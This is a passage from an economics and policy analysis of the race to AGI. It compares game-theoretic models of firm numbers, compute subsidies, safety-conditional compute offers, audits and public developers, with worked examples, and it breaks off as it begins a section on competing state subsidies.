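Suppose the whole industry has a fixed pool of resources, enough to reach AGI in one year on average if all of it went into speed. A single firm that owned the pool would put 14% of it into speed and take about seven years. Two equal firms would put 22% into speed, and five would put in 27% and take under four years. The risk of disaster rises with that share, also from 14% to 22% to 27%.

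Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this effect fragmentation. When more firms share a pool of the same size, more of it goes into speed. Only the winner gets the prize, but every firm suffers from a disaster. A careful firm therefore gives up some of its own chance of winning, and its care mostly protects it against its own mistakes while leaving it exposed to other firms' mistakes.

Other models give conflicting results on whether more competitors make a race riskier, depending on how they represent the race. In Gan's model of three laboratories, adding more makes each one more willing to accept risk to arrive sooner. If each laboratory brings its own hazard, its research share can fall as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively irresponsible*, reached nearly the opposite result a year before co-writing the AGI paper.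 In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further ones reduce recklessness. All players end up choosing the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible.

### The critical number of firms

As the number of firms grows, each one's chance of winning falls and the risk of disaster rises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of AGI to the firms turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway.

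In the simplified race, each of two firms sharing the pool has a 39% chance of winning the prize safely and a 22% chance of suffering a disaster, so AGI is worth 0.17 to it on average. With five firms, each firm's chance of winning safely falls to 15% and its chance of disaster rises to 27%, so AGI is worth −0.13 to it on average.

A firm that dropped out of the five-firm race would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by the other four. Staying in the race is worth −0.09 to each firm and leaving is worth −0.19, allowing for the delay before AGI arrives. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda likewise says that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

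This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while building the technology. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks do not show that the industry has passed the critical number, because two firms that both expect to gain from AGI could also prefer a slower race.

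The critical number depends on how firms value the prize and the disaster, and a government cannot observe those values directly. In the simplified race it is 2 + 1/*D*, where *D* is each firm's loss from a disaster relative to the value of the prize. It is three when the loss equals the prize's value and four when the loss is half that. Firms that worry less about disaster have a higher critical number because they still expect to gain from AGI in a more crowded race.

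### Why extra resources can lower or raise the risk

Let *k* stand for a firm's resources compared with its impatience. At a discount rate of 10%, *k* is 1 if a firm that put everything into speed would need ten years on average to reach AGI, and 10 if it would need one year. When each of *n* equal firms has chosen its best reply to the others, the share *x* satisfies:

1 − 4*x* + *kx*[(*n* − 1) − (3*n* − 1)*x*] = 0

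1. If resources are very scarce, *k* is close to zero and the equation reduces to 1 − 4*x* = 0. Every firm puts a quarter of its resources into speed, whatever the number of rivals.
2. If resources are very plentiful, the part in square brackets dominates, and the share approaches (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1). That is a fifth with two firms, a quarter with three and two sevenths with five.
3. As firms get more resources, their choice moves from a quarter towards the share in step 2. The risk therefore falls with two firms, stays the same with three and rises with five.

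The table gives the results for firms with *k* = 1 and for firms with ten times as much.

| Firms | Risk, scarce resources | Risk, ten times as much | Average wait for AGI, scarce resources | Average wait, ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 21 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | 7.5 years | 0.7 years |

This happens because firms care about when AGI arrives. In a race between two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so it accepts some extra risk to get it sooner. With more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so both firms can be more careful. With five firms, each expects to lose from AGI on average, so it has a reason to postpone AGI and spends less on speed. Extra resources shorten the wait so much that spending less on speed delays AGI only a little, and each firm then concentrates on winning.

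UChicago Harris explains small markets more simply, saying that extra resources let firms spend on safety as well as capability. In a crowded race, firms could do the same but use the extra resources to compete.

### Limits on resources

A government can limit resources by capping the compute each firm may use, taxing it or withholding a subsidy. Such a limit always delays AGI. It also makes AGI safer above the critical number, but below that number each firm spends a smaller share on safety. In the table, cutting two firms' resources to a tenth raises the risk from 21.4% to 23.9%.

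Despite that increase, the limit could still be worthwhile because it postpones AGI by almost 19 years on average and lowers the chance of a disaster within the first ten years from 21% to 9%. A government that expects to use the delay to improve its institutions or safety methods might accept a somewhat higher risk at the end of it, but a government that cares only about the final outcome would not.

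Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider consolidation, meaning fewer and larger firms. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capability. In the simplified race, merging five firms into two without changing the total pool lowers the risk from 27% to 22%. That drop is about twice the largest change in the table, even though the table compares firms whose resources differ tenfold.

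Consolidation has drawbacks that a model of firms' payoffs leaves out. It gives the remaining companies more power over customers and the state. A government that pays for their compute would also find it harder to punish one of them or let it fail.

The argument also applies to the aid that public compute programmes often give smaller companies. In a sold-out market, a voucher for a newcomer takes chips from existing users. If the newcomer joins the race to AGI, the result is fragmentation. If it builds a hospital scheduling tool instead, it isn't competing in that race, and the voucher takes some resources out of it.

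### A public developer that puts safety first

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, the public project offers a safer route to AGI, and its presence encourages private competitors to behave more cautiously. This effect on competitors requires the project to put safety ahead of speed, and private firms have to believe that it will keep doing so.

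The simplified race also has a more exact condition, which is that a private firm must be better off if the public developer wins than it is in the current race. A private firm hurries partly because it dislikes what will happen if someone else wins, so it hurries less when that outcome is less bad.

In the five-firm example, the race is worth −0.09 to each firm. Suppose a public developer joins and gives the firms nothing if it wins. If it carries a 5% risk of disaster, its victory is worth −0.05 to a private firm, which is better than −0.09, so the firm spends slightly less on speed. If it carries a 20% risk, its victory is worth −0.20, and the firm spends slightly more on speed. The public developer's risk therefore has to be below about 9% for private firms to spend less on speed, even though their own risk is 27%.

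With two private firms, the race is worth +0.12 to each. Even a perfectly safe public developer would then make them hurry if it kept all the benefits, because it would be another rival for the prize. To make them more cautious, it would have to share its success, for example by licensing its system cheaply to the firms that lost. If the risk were 5%, giving each losing firm a quarter of the prize would be enough.

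A cautious developer is also slow, so a public project that has as many resources as one of the five private firms but puts only 5% of them into speed would win about one race in 28. The overall risk would fall from 27.3% to 26.5%. If the project had as many resources as all five firms together, it would win about 16% of races and the risk would fall to 23.7%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the races the public project wins, since the private firms' risk falls by only about 0.2 percentage points. The extra public resources also bring AGI forward in this example, from 3.7 years to 3.1.

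Private sites are already much larger than the largest planned public machines, so a public developer working on a research cluster would be too small to affect the race much by this route. Its safety research could still help everyone if other firms adopted it.

According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model they slow down only partly, and Gan notes that their response depends on how the prize is shared and may not support the careful firm at all. A single cautious public developer would then achieve much less than a rule that binds every firm.

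Fudenberg and Koh examine what makes restraint believable. In their model, two firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop, and the risk of disaster rises as the more advanced firm goes further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition cannot push the technology past a definite limit. If they find out slowly enough, both may race forever, because a firm that stopped would lose ground before its rival noticed. Both also race until disaster if each thinks it likely that its rival will never stop. Quick detection does not always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait until the other has stopped. A public developer that wants to slow its rivals would therefore have to show them what it is doing in real time and convince them that the next government will not reverse the policy.

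### Where the 2023 model agrees

In both models, more compute always speeds up the race but can make it either safer or riskier. Both also give similar reasons to doubt that aid to weaker competitors makes the race safer. In the 2023 model, a smaller gap can make the leader less careful when better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. In the 2026 model, adding a competitor shifts resources towards speed.

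In the 2023 model, the direction of the effect depends on whether θ exceeds α/β, which is a fact about the technology. The number of developers does not appear in that condition, so the condition is the same for two identical companies as for ten. In the 2026 model, the number of firms determines the direction.

The two models treat time differently. The 2023 model leaves out timing and assumes that somebody always wins the prize. A developer can affect who wins and how safely, but not when AGI arrives, so its choice doesn't depend on whether it would prefer AGI to come late or never. In the 2026 model, spending on speed makes AGI arrive sooner, so the choice depends on whether the firms want AGI to come, which depends on how many firms there are.

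In the simplified race, doubling spending on both speed and safety leaves a firm's risk unchanged, which corresponds to θ = α/β in the 2023 model. The changes in risk in the table therefore come entirely from the date of arrival.

Developers in the 2023 model buy compute at a set price and can choose to spend less, while firms in the 2026 model have a given amount of resources and must use it on speed or safety. The 2023 model suits a market with idle chips, and the 2026 model suits one where chips are sold out.

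A real race could meet only one of the two conditions for a safe subsidy. Canale's measurements suggest that the cost of known safety training grows more slowly than model size, which favours cheap compute under the 2023 condition. But if there are too many developers, the 2026 model predicts that cheap compute would make the race less safe. A government would need to know which effect was larger, and comparing them would require a model that includes both calendar time and a realistic relation between safety and performance.

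### How people behave when they fall behind

The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model are equals. Fudenberg and Koh describe the model as adding market structure to Armstrong and colleagues' static race model, in which nobody reacts to a rival's progress during the race. A subsidy for chosen developers creates a leader and a laggard, so its effect depends partly on what the laggard does.

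*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

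From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum set by the experimenters (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60% maximum had a 40% chance of a setback. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points from each round.

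Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often under a 90% maximum as under 60%. Their attitude to risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, did not predict their choices.

The clearest other pattern in the data was imitation. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

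The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step the player was ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that left out the player's first-round choice. When only the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimated odds of choosing it again rose slightly with the player's lead.

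These later analyses show associations, which Fernández Domingos and Han do not treat as proof of cause. No group played without a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The danger fell only on the winner, whereas a disaster in the models harms everyone. More than half of the participants came from South Africa or Poland, and they played for small sums, in a situation very different from that of a board deciding whether to delay a product.

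Still, the pattern resembles a reaction in the 2023 model, where a developer that loses ground moves compute from safety to performance. A company without a subsidy might do the same if it saw a subsidised rival pull ahead. The imitation result offers some support for a cautious public developer, since players were more likely to play Safe if their rival had just done so. It also suggests that one reckless company could undo this benefit, although each player in this experiment had only one rival to copy.

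In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, gave the same two-player game to seven language models and added races with three to five players. The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind, and even models that chose Unsafe equally often overall reacted differently to rivals. Adding players did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe choices.

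Pham and colleagues also used 41 questions to check whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected winnings. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or just relabeling the two options, could change their next choice. The repetition therefore neither confirms nor refutes the human result, and a government could not safely use such simulations to predict how companies would react to a subsidy.

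### Who captures a compute subsidy

All these models assume that a subsidy reaches the developer the government meant to help. But many companies do not run their own models. They pay a provider such as OpenAI to adapt one to their data (fine-tuning) and pay again each time they use it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider that sells these services to two competing companies, which sell products to the public.

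Qian and colleagues find that compute subsidies leave the public better off only when the costs of compute and data preparation are fairly low. In some of those cases, the provider and its customers also earn more. But when compute itself becomes cheaper, the provider's profits rise while its customers' profits may fall. Cheaper compute lets the provider charge less for fine-tuning, so both customers can improve their products. Earlier research they cite suggests that competing on quality can reduce the customers' profits.

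A subsidy for small companies could therefore end up partly with the provider, which may itself be a frontier developer. The government would then be unintentionally adding to the resources of a firm in the race. Below the critical number, this could give the firm more room for safety, but above it, the money would make the race faster and more dangerous.

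## Models of compute offered in return for safety

A government can offer cheap compute only to developers that follow safety practices, so that the subsidy doesn't simply speed up the race. Each model below covers part of this arrangement, but none includes a government that sells compute conditionally to developers in a race.

### When a developer accepts the terms

A developer accepts a condition only if the discount is worth more than the cost of complying plus the lost chance of winning:

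*D* > *C* + Δ*q* × *V*

*D* is the money the discount saves, and *C* is the cost of compliance, such as staff and audits. Δ*q* is the fall in the developer's chance of winning, and *V* is the value of the prize.

Suppose a developer buys 100 units of compute at a price of 1 each, and the government offers 30% off 20 of them, which saves 6. In return, the developer must hold back each new model for safety tests, which lowers its chance of winning a prize of 200 by 5 percentage points. That is an expected loss of 10, so the developer refuses even if the tests themselves are free. For the developer to accept, the government would have to raise the discount above 50%, extend it to 34 units, or choose a condition that lowers the chance of winning by less than 3 points.

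An offer of compute in return for safety tests attracts the companies whose behaviour it changes least. A company outside the race will accept almost any terms, because they can't hurt its chance of winning. A developer that already does the tests will also accept, and the government then gives it compute for testing that would have happened anyway.

The formula overstates how much a developer loses under mild conditions, because the developer also gains a little from a lower risk of disaster. In the 2023 model, each developer has already chosen the split between safety and performance that suits it best, so it loses almost nothing from a small move away from that split. The loss grows roughly with the square of the move, so a condition half as strict would cause about a quarter of the loss.

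The cost of accepting also depends on what rivals do. Suppose two developers are level and the condition lowers performance by 20%. If only one accepts, its share of total performance, and so its chance of winning, falls from 50% to 44%, which costs it 11 on a prize of 200. If both accept, they stay level and each keeps its discount of 6. But each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse. The government could avoid this with a contract that takes effect only when both have signed. A developer would then gain nothing by refusing, because its rival would not be bound either. This works only among developers that the government can sign up, and a foreign rival would still gain from the delay.

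A government can also make refusing more expensive. If it charged a 5% tax on all the compute of a developer that refused, refusing would cost 11 (5 in tax and 6 in lost discount), while the condition costs 10. In a sold-out market, a developer that refuses may get no extra chips. The offer is then worth whatever the extra chips would earn, which could be much more than the discount, but those chips would also speed up the developer.

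### Substitution between public and private compute

A government could instead give a developer compute that it may use only for safety work. Suppose the developer has 100 units of its own, 10 in safety work and 90 in capability work, and receives 20 public units reserved for safety. It can do its existing safety work on the public units and move its own 10 to capability work. Safety compute then rises by 10 units, not 20, and capability compute also rises by 10.

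The table shows the effects of other grant sizes if the developer wants no more safety than it already has. The last column applies the 2023 model's formula for safety, with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1 and a developer that starts out 90% safe.

| Public units reserved for safety | Units used for safety | Units used for capability | Chance of causing no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 95 | 89.8% |
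| 10 | 10 | 100 | 89.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 92.4% |
| 40 | 40 | 100 | 94.5% |

A grant no larger than the developer's existing safety budget is a capability subsidy, and it makes the developer slightly less safe whenever θ is above zero. Only the part of a grant above that budget has to go into extra safety work. If the developer kept its own 10 units in safety work, the grant of 20 would raise its chance of causing no disaster to 94.0%.

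Real developers might not move everything, but there is reason to expect them to move a lot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. Both the provider and the companies can pay for training data that prevents errors such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. Each company has a target level of safety, which depends on the cost of accidents and the cost of data, and it buys only enough data to fill the gap the provider leaves. If the target is 100, a company buys 70 when the provider supplies 30, and 40 when the provider supplies 60. Total safety rises above 100 only if the provider alone supplies more than that. Companies would probably react the same way if a state supplied the safety work instead, although the model leaves out catastrophic risks.

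### What an audit would have to cover

An audit of only the public units would find all 20 in safety work and miss the 10 that the developer had moved. A rule that the developer must keep its own 10 units on safety would be better, but the developer could cut its safety work before applying. The auditor therefore has to check what share of the company's total compute goes to safety. With a floor of 25% on all 120 units, the developer must use 30 for safety, which leaves 90 for capability, as before.

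*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, describes such an audit in detail. The group, which forecasts AI progress, wants American law to impose the rule on all frontier developers, with no subsidy in return. For example, each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers, and use at least 25% for safety research or donate it to safety non-profits. Outside auditors with access much like an employee's would check the figures.

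Auditors would also have trouble telling safety research from capability research, because much safety research improves capability. To avoid this problem, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company that used those chips for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

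Too much openness would make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best code and algorithms out of experiments they had to publish. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting the floor at about 5%, so that little harm would result even if companies misused all of it. Companies could withhold agreed items, such as code that reveals a model's design. The floor would rise once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability progress.

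The floor for customers needs its own safeguards, because a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model, count this as customer use and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

Officials would also find it harder to use simple shares against a company they disliked than to use judgments of how risky it is, because the shares apply equally to everyone. This matters even more under conditional access, where a government chooses who gets cheap compute.

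But a strict audit removes much of the developer's reason to sign. With the 25% floor, the developer does the same amount of capability work as before, and it has to open its offices to auditors and publish research. With a 20% floor, it would use 24 units for safety and 96 for capability. The 6 extra capability units are its reward for signing, and the government pays for 20 units to get 14 more in safety work. Because signing is voluntary, the government has to accept some substitution.

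### Rewarding careful developers and slowing careless ones

A compute discount speeds up careful developers, while denying compute slows down careless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares rewards and punishments of this kind.

In their model, pairs of teams race for a prize. A careful team moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost in every round. A careless team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. The teams share a small income each round, and the first to finish wins the prize, which is thousands of times as large. If they tie, they split it. If a careless team wins, it suffers a disaster with probability *p* and loses everything. Teams tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own.

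Because the prize is so large, only *s* and *p* matter. If every team is careful, each pair finishes at speed 1 and splits the prize. If they are all careless, each pair finishes *s* times as fast but loses a share *p* of its winnings to disaster. Carelessness is better for the group when *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether carelessness spreads is a different matter:

1. Per round, and as a fraction of the prize, a careful team earns ½ against another careful team and nothing against a careless one.
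2. A careless team earns (1 − *p*)*s* against a careful team and half of that against a careless one.
3. The careless team's total is larger when (1 − *p*) × 3*s*/2 exceeds ½, which means when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If careless teams are one and a half times as fast as careful ones and the risk is between 33% and 78%, all teams would be better off if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads.

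Other developers, not a government, provide the incentives in this model. A punisher is always careful and slows down any rival that was careless in the previous round, but loses some speed itself. A rewarder is always careful and speeds up careful rivals, also losing some speed. Han and colleagues found that a punishment strong enough to stop a careless rival altogether makes careful behavior win out at all risks from 33% to 78%, even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. A reward helps only if the rival gains more speed than the rewarder loses. For example, if the rival gains 3 and the rewarder loses 1.5, careful behavior wins out at any risk above 44%. Rewarders still stay rare, because teams that accept rewards and give none do better.

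Punishment can also go too far, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. When the risk is below 33% and punishment is strong and takes little to impose, teams become careful even though the group would gain more from taking the risk. Rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the better choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishments may work better when it is clearly dangerous.

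This argument depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the careless winner, which loses its prize. If a disaster could also harm the public, carelessness would be worth allowing only at a risk far below 33%, and there would be much less reason to worry about over-regulation.

Unlike the rewarders in this model, a government doesn't have to slow down to reward other teams. Suppose it raises the speed of every careful team from 1 to 1.2, while careless teams still move at 1.5. By the same steps, carelessness now spreads at any risk below 73%, down from 78%, so the subsidy has achieved little. Once the careful teams are faster than 1.5, they win every race against careless ones, and care spreads whatever the risk. A subsidy in such a race therefore has to close the whole speed gap. If speed grows with the square root of compute, as in the examples for the 2023 model, each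 careful developer needs 2.25 times as much compute.

Han and colleagues also tested a rule under which careless teams that are caught lose all their earnings for that round. The results hardly changed, because those earnings are tiny compared with the prize. A developer that expects to win a large prize would probably care just as little about losing one year's discount. Adding teams that start careful and then copy their rival's last move did not help either. In the later experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, however, people often copied their rivals.

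### Conditions on safety spending and conditions on speed

Han and colleagues model a team as either careful or careless, whereas Gan's model lets three laboratories choose how much compute to devote to capability research. This makes it possible to compare a condition on safety spending with a condition on speed. The model covers the period between an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Setting the same research share for all three laboratories, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, would lengthen this period from 18 months to 69.

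Gan explains the difference by asking when a laboratory would accept one more month of delay. A delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, which reduces the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period, equal to 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%). Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers the hazard by 0.0025, which makes up for getting the benefits later. A racing laboratory waits only if the month lowers it by about 0.083. The extra amount has two sources:

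- About 0.005 arises because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates.
- About 0.075 arises because a month's lead improves its chance of the commercial prize. A lead of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Requiring laboratories to use a share of their compute for safety does not change this reward for speed. If every laboratory devotes 25% to safety, the chance of catastrophe is still 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limits their research. By Gan's formulas, the safety share alone would have lowered the chance to about 46% if the laboratories had kept research at 50% of their compute. They raise it to 75% instead, and the faster race removes about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

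The table compares conditions that bind one laboratory with conditions that bind all laboratories. The safety share stays at 5% unless otherwise noted.

| Condition | Laboratories bound | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% |
| Capability research at 10% of compute | One | 68% |
| Capability research at 10% of compute | All three | 52% |
| Capability research at 0.06% of compute | One | 57% |
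| Capability research at 0.06% of compute | All three | 6% |
| Best common research share that delays AI by at most 12 months | All three | 47% |
| Safety share of 25% | All three | 54% |
| Safety share of 25%, with a common rule on research | All three | 4% |

A subsidy's conditions bind only those who take it. If one of the three laboratories accepts a limit on its research, risk falls only 27% to 30% as much as it would if the limit bound all three. The rivals cut their own research a little, from 50% to 35% in the strictest case. If the company that accepts the limit isn't one of the leaders, the limit has almost no effect on the race.

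A speed condition is also very expensive for a laboratory to accept if its rivals do not. According to Gan's formulas, a laboratory that cut its research to 0.06% would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. If it cut its research to 10%, its chance would fall to about 20%. With the prize of 200 used in the discount example, the expected losses would be 64 and 28, against a saving of 6. A safety share is much easier to accept, since the laboratory can take the compute from its customers without falling behind, but it also does less.

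Speed limits look better in these figures partly because the common rule is so extreme. Limiting capability research to 0.06% of compute for almost six years is nearly a pause, and few governments would keep to it while foreign rivals carried on. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. With delay limited to 12 months, the common rule reduces the risk to 47%, only modestly lower than under the 25% safety share.

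The model probably also overstates how strongly laboratories react to a safety floor. Its laboratories earn nothing from serving customers, so they give up all their customer compute to race, whereas real companies need the revenue. A floor on customer compute would prevent this reaction directly. The AI Futures Project suggests 70% for customers and 25% for safety, which would leave only 5% for capability research and so limit how fast capabilities advance.

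Gan's illustrative 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose them "for the sake of example". Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research and then chose the value of a lead that produces this split, so the importance of the prize is partly assumed. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the commercial prize explains less of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, adjusting the prize cannot make the model reproduce a race at full speed.

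Gan also considers publication. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In return for compute, a government could therefore ask laboratories to publish their findings instead of limiting their speed. But the effect depends on every laboratory publishing everything immediately, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

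In practice, governments have found it easier to agree on safety effort than on speed. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model implies that the accord could reduce risk but would not slow the race.

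*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when two companies would slow down without government involvement. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and each company continuously chooses how fast to go. In one pattern of behaviour they study, the company that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A compute subsidy for the follower would then shorten the leader's pause. A condition that binds only the follower would require restraint from the company with the least reason to accept it. Binding the leader instead would partly require something it might do anyway.

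### Who should give up compute for safety

If a government imposes a larger safety share, a laboratory must take the compute from another use. Gan's paper on safety compute compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. One laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% with customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to AI.

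Taking compute from customers or from capability research adds the same amount of safety work. Taking it from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before the more dangerous systems arrive. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that the laboratory will no longer need for capability research once the AI is finished. If customers can use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's compute at that point, they lose less by giving up some compute now. Otherwise, they lose less if the compute comes from capability research.

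The result changes with the size of the programme, because each further unit that customers lose is worth more to them than the last. Once customers have to give up about 30% of their services during the period, taking compute from capability research is cheaper in every case. It is also cheaper when research takes more than 64% of a laboratory's compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, which Gan cites, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be lower than 64%.

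Timing matters more than the choice of source. If customers give up 11.5% of their services, the laboratory can keep a constant 14.8% of its compute in safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the laboratory does most of the safety work early, the same sacrifice lowers it to 51%. Early research protects against all the danger that follows, and customers lose less because the laboratory's compute and models are still modest. The best schedule Gan found starts with over a third of the compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. A government that gives a fixed amount of safety compute every year would therefore reduce the risk less than one that gives most of it at the start.

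Gan's paper doesn't consider public compute, which could increase safety research without taking compute from customers or capability research. Raising safety from 5% to 14.8% of a one-gigawatt site takes 98 MW, which would cost about $830 million a year at Epoch AI's estimate. Solstice, the largest machine planned by the US Department of Energy, could supply about twice that much compute. A large government could provide this, although leading companies will soon run several gigawatts each. Public compute would also rely on Gan's assumption that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute and enforce the split. Otherwise, the laboratory could move its own 5% from safety to other uses.

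### Audits, fines and subsidies compared

A government could also drop the bargain and simply require safety. Tsoy compares the main options in the model of a provider and its business customers:

- Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety raise the total or leave it unchanged, and they need little public money. They also reduce profits, so a very strict minimum could make companies stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.
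- Fines for accidents work in a similar way, by making each accident more expensive.
- Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but the public has to pay for them.

A subsidy increases total safety work only if it goes to the party whose spending determines that total. If the customer companies are still buying safety data themselves, the government should subsidise them, because they would offset a subsidy to the provider by cutting their own spending by the same amount. If the provider already does so much that the companies buy none, the government should subsidise the provider. A compute programme that subsidises the wrong side would fund safety work that someone else would have done anyway.

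Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study a developer that builds a general model and a company that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a badly designed minimum for safety investment can lower overall safety, because the developer relies on the adapting company to meet the requirement and does less itself. Compute vouchers often go to companies that adapt other people's models, so weak safety terms on the vouchers could make the frontier developer less careful. Better-designed rules can improve safety and leave both companies better off.

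Tsoy's model does not produce this backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and leaving out competition and bargaining over fees. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which makes every kind of audit look better than it would be in practice.

### A voluntary scheme that pays for itself

The subsidies above cost public money, and the mandatory rules require power over every developer, which no government has internationally. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to need neither. A neutral body would arrange for rival laboratories to share compute, data and discoveries that do not directly compete. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. The fee would be a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others, which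 here is the extra risk of disaster from speeding up both laboratories.

Suppose two laboratories are each worth 100, and sharing raises their combined value by 10%, a gain of 20. If they arranged the deal themselves, finding what to share, agreeing on ownership and checking on each other would cost 15. The matchmaker can do this work cheaply and charges 8.

1. The fee of 8 is below the gain of 20, so the laboratories prefer the deal to no deal.
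2. It is also below the 15 that a private deal would cost, so they go through the matchmaker. Each gains 6, compared with 2.5 from a private deal.
3. Once they know each other, they could make the next deal privately and save 4 each. The matchmaker would then exclude them from later deals, which are worth 6 each to them. This is enough to stop them if they expect a steady flow of such deals.

This arrangement makes access to compute conditional without using public money. The laboratories pay for safety research and in return get compute they could not otherwise share. Kapelko argues that large laboratories would gain far more from cooperation than any reasonable fee would cost them.

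That may not hold for a fee that covers the expected harm. If a deal raised the chance of a disaster costing 10,000 by only 0.3 percentage points, the fee would have to be 30, and the laboratories would not pay that for a gain of 20. They could still make a private deal for 15, in which case the race would speed up and the fund would get nothing. They would sign at a lower fee, but it would no longer cover the expected harm.

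The research that the fund pays for can also advance AI capabilities. Kapelko proves that if the share that leaks in this way is above a critical level, the fund cannot make AI safe before the leading laboratory is ready to release it, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. Below that level, more deals help at first. But in the stricter version of the calculation, if there is any leak, adding deals eventually does harm, because the leak grows in proportion to the number of deals, while the time needed to make AI safe shrinks only with the square root of that number.

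Kapelko's remedy is to fund only projects that score low on a published measure of how closely safety work tracks general capability. Kapelko argues that even with a weak filter, the money would be no worse spent than today's safety funding, which has no common filter. But that comparison covers only the research and leaves out the deals that raise the money, which would still speed up the laboratories. Many of those deals would not happen without the matchmaker.

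## When two states subsidise compute at once

The models of races between developers include at most one government. The United States and China each have developers, and either government may change the price of compute in response to the other. Each state sets the price its developers pay, and the developers then decide how much compute to buy and how to divide it between speed and safety. To set its price well, a state has to predict how its own developers, the foreign developers and the foreign government will react.

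### Why both states subsidise

Economists analysed competing subsidies in ordinary industries in the 1980s. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) models two firms from different countries that compete for the same export market and can lower their production costs through research.

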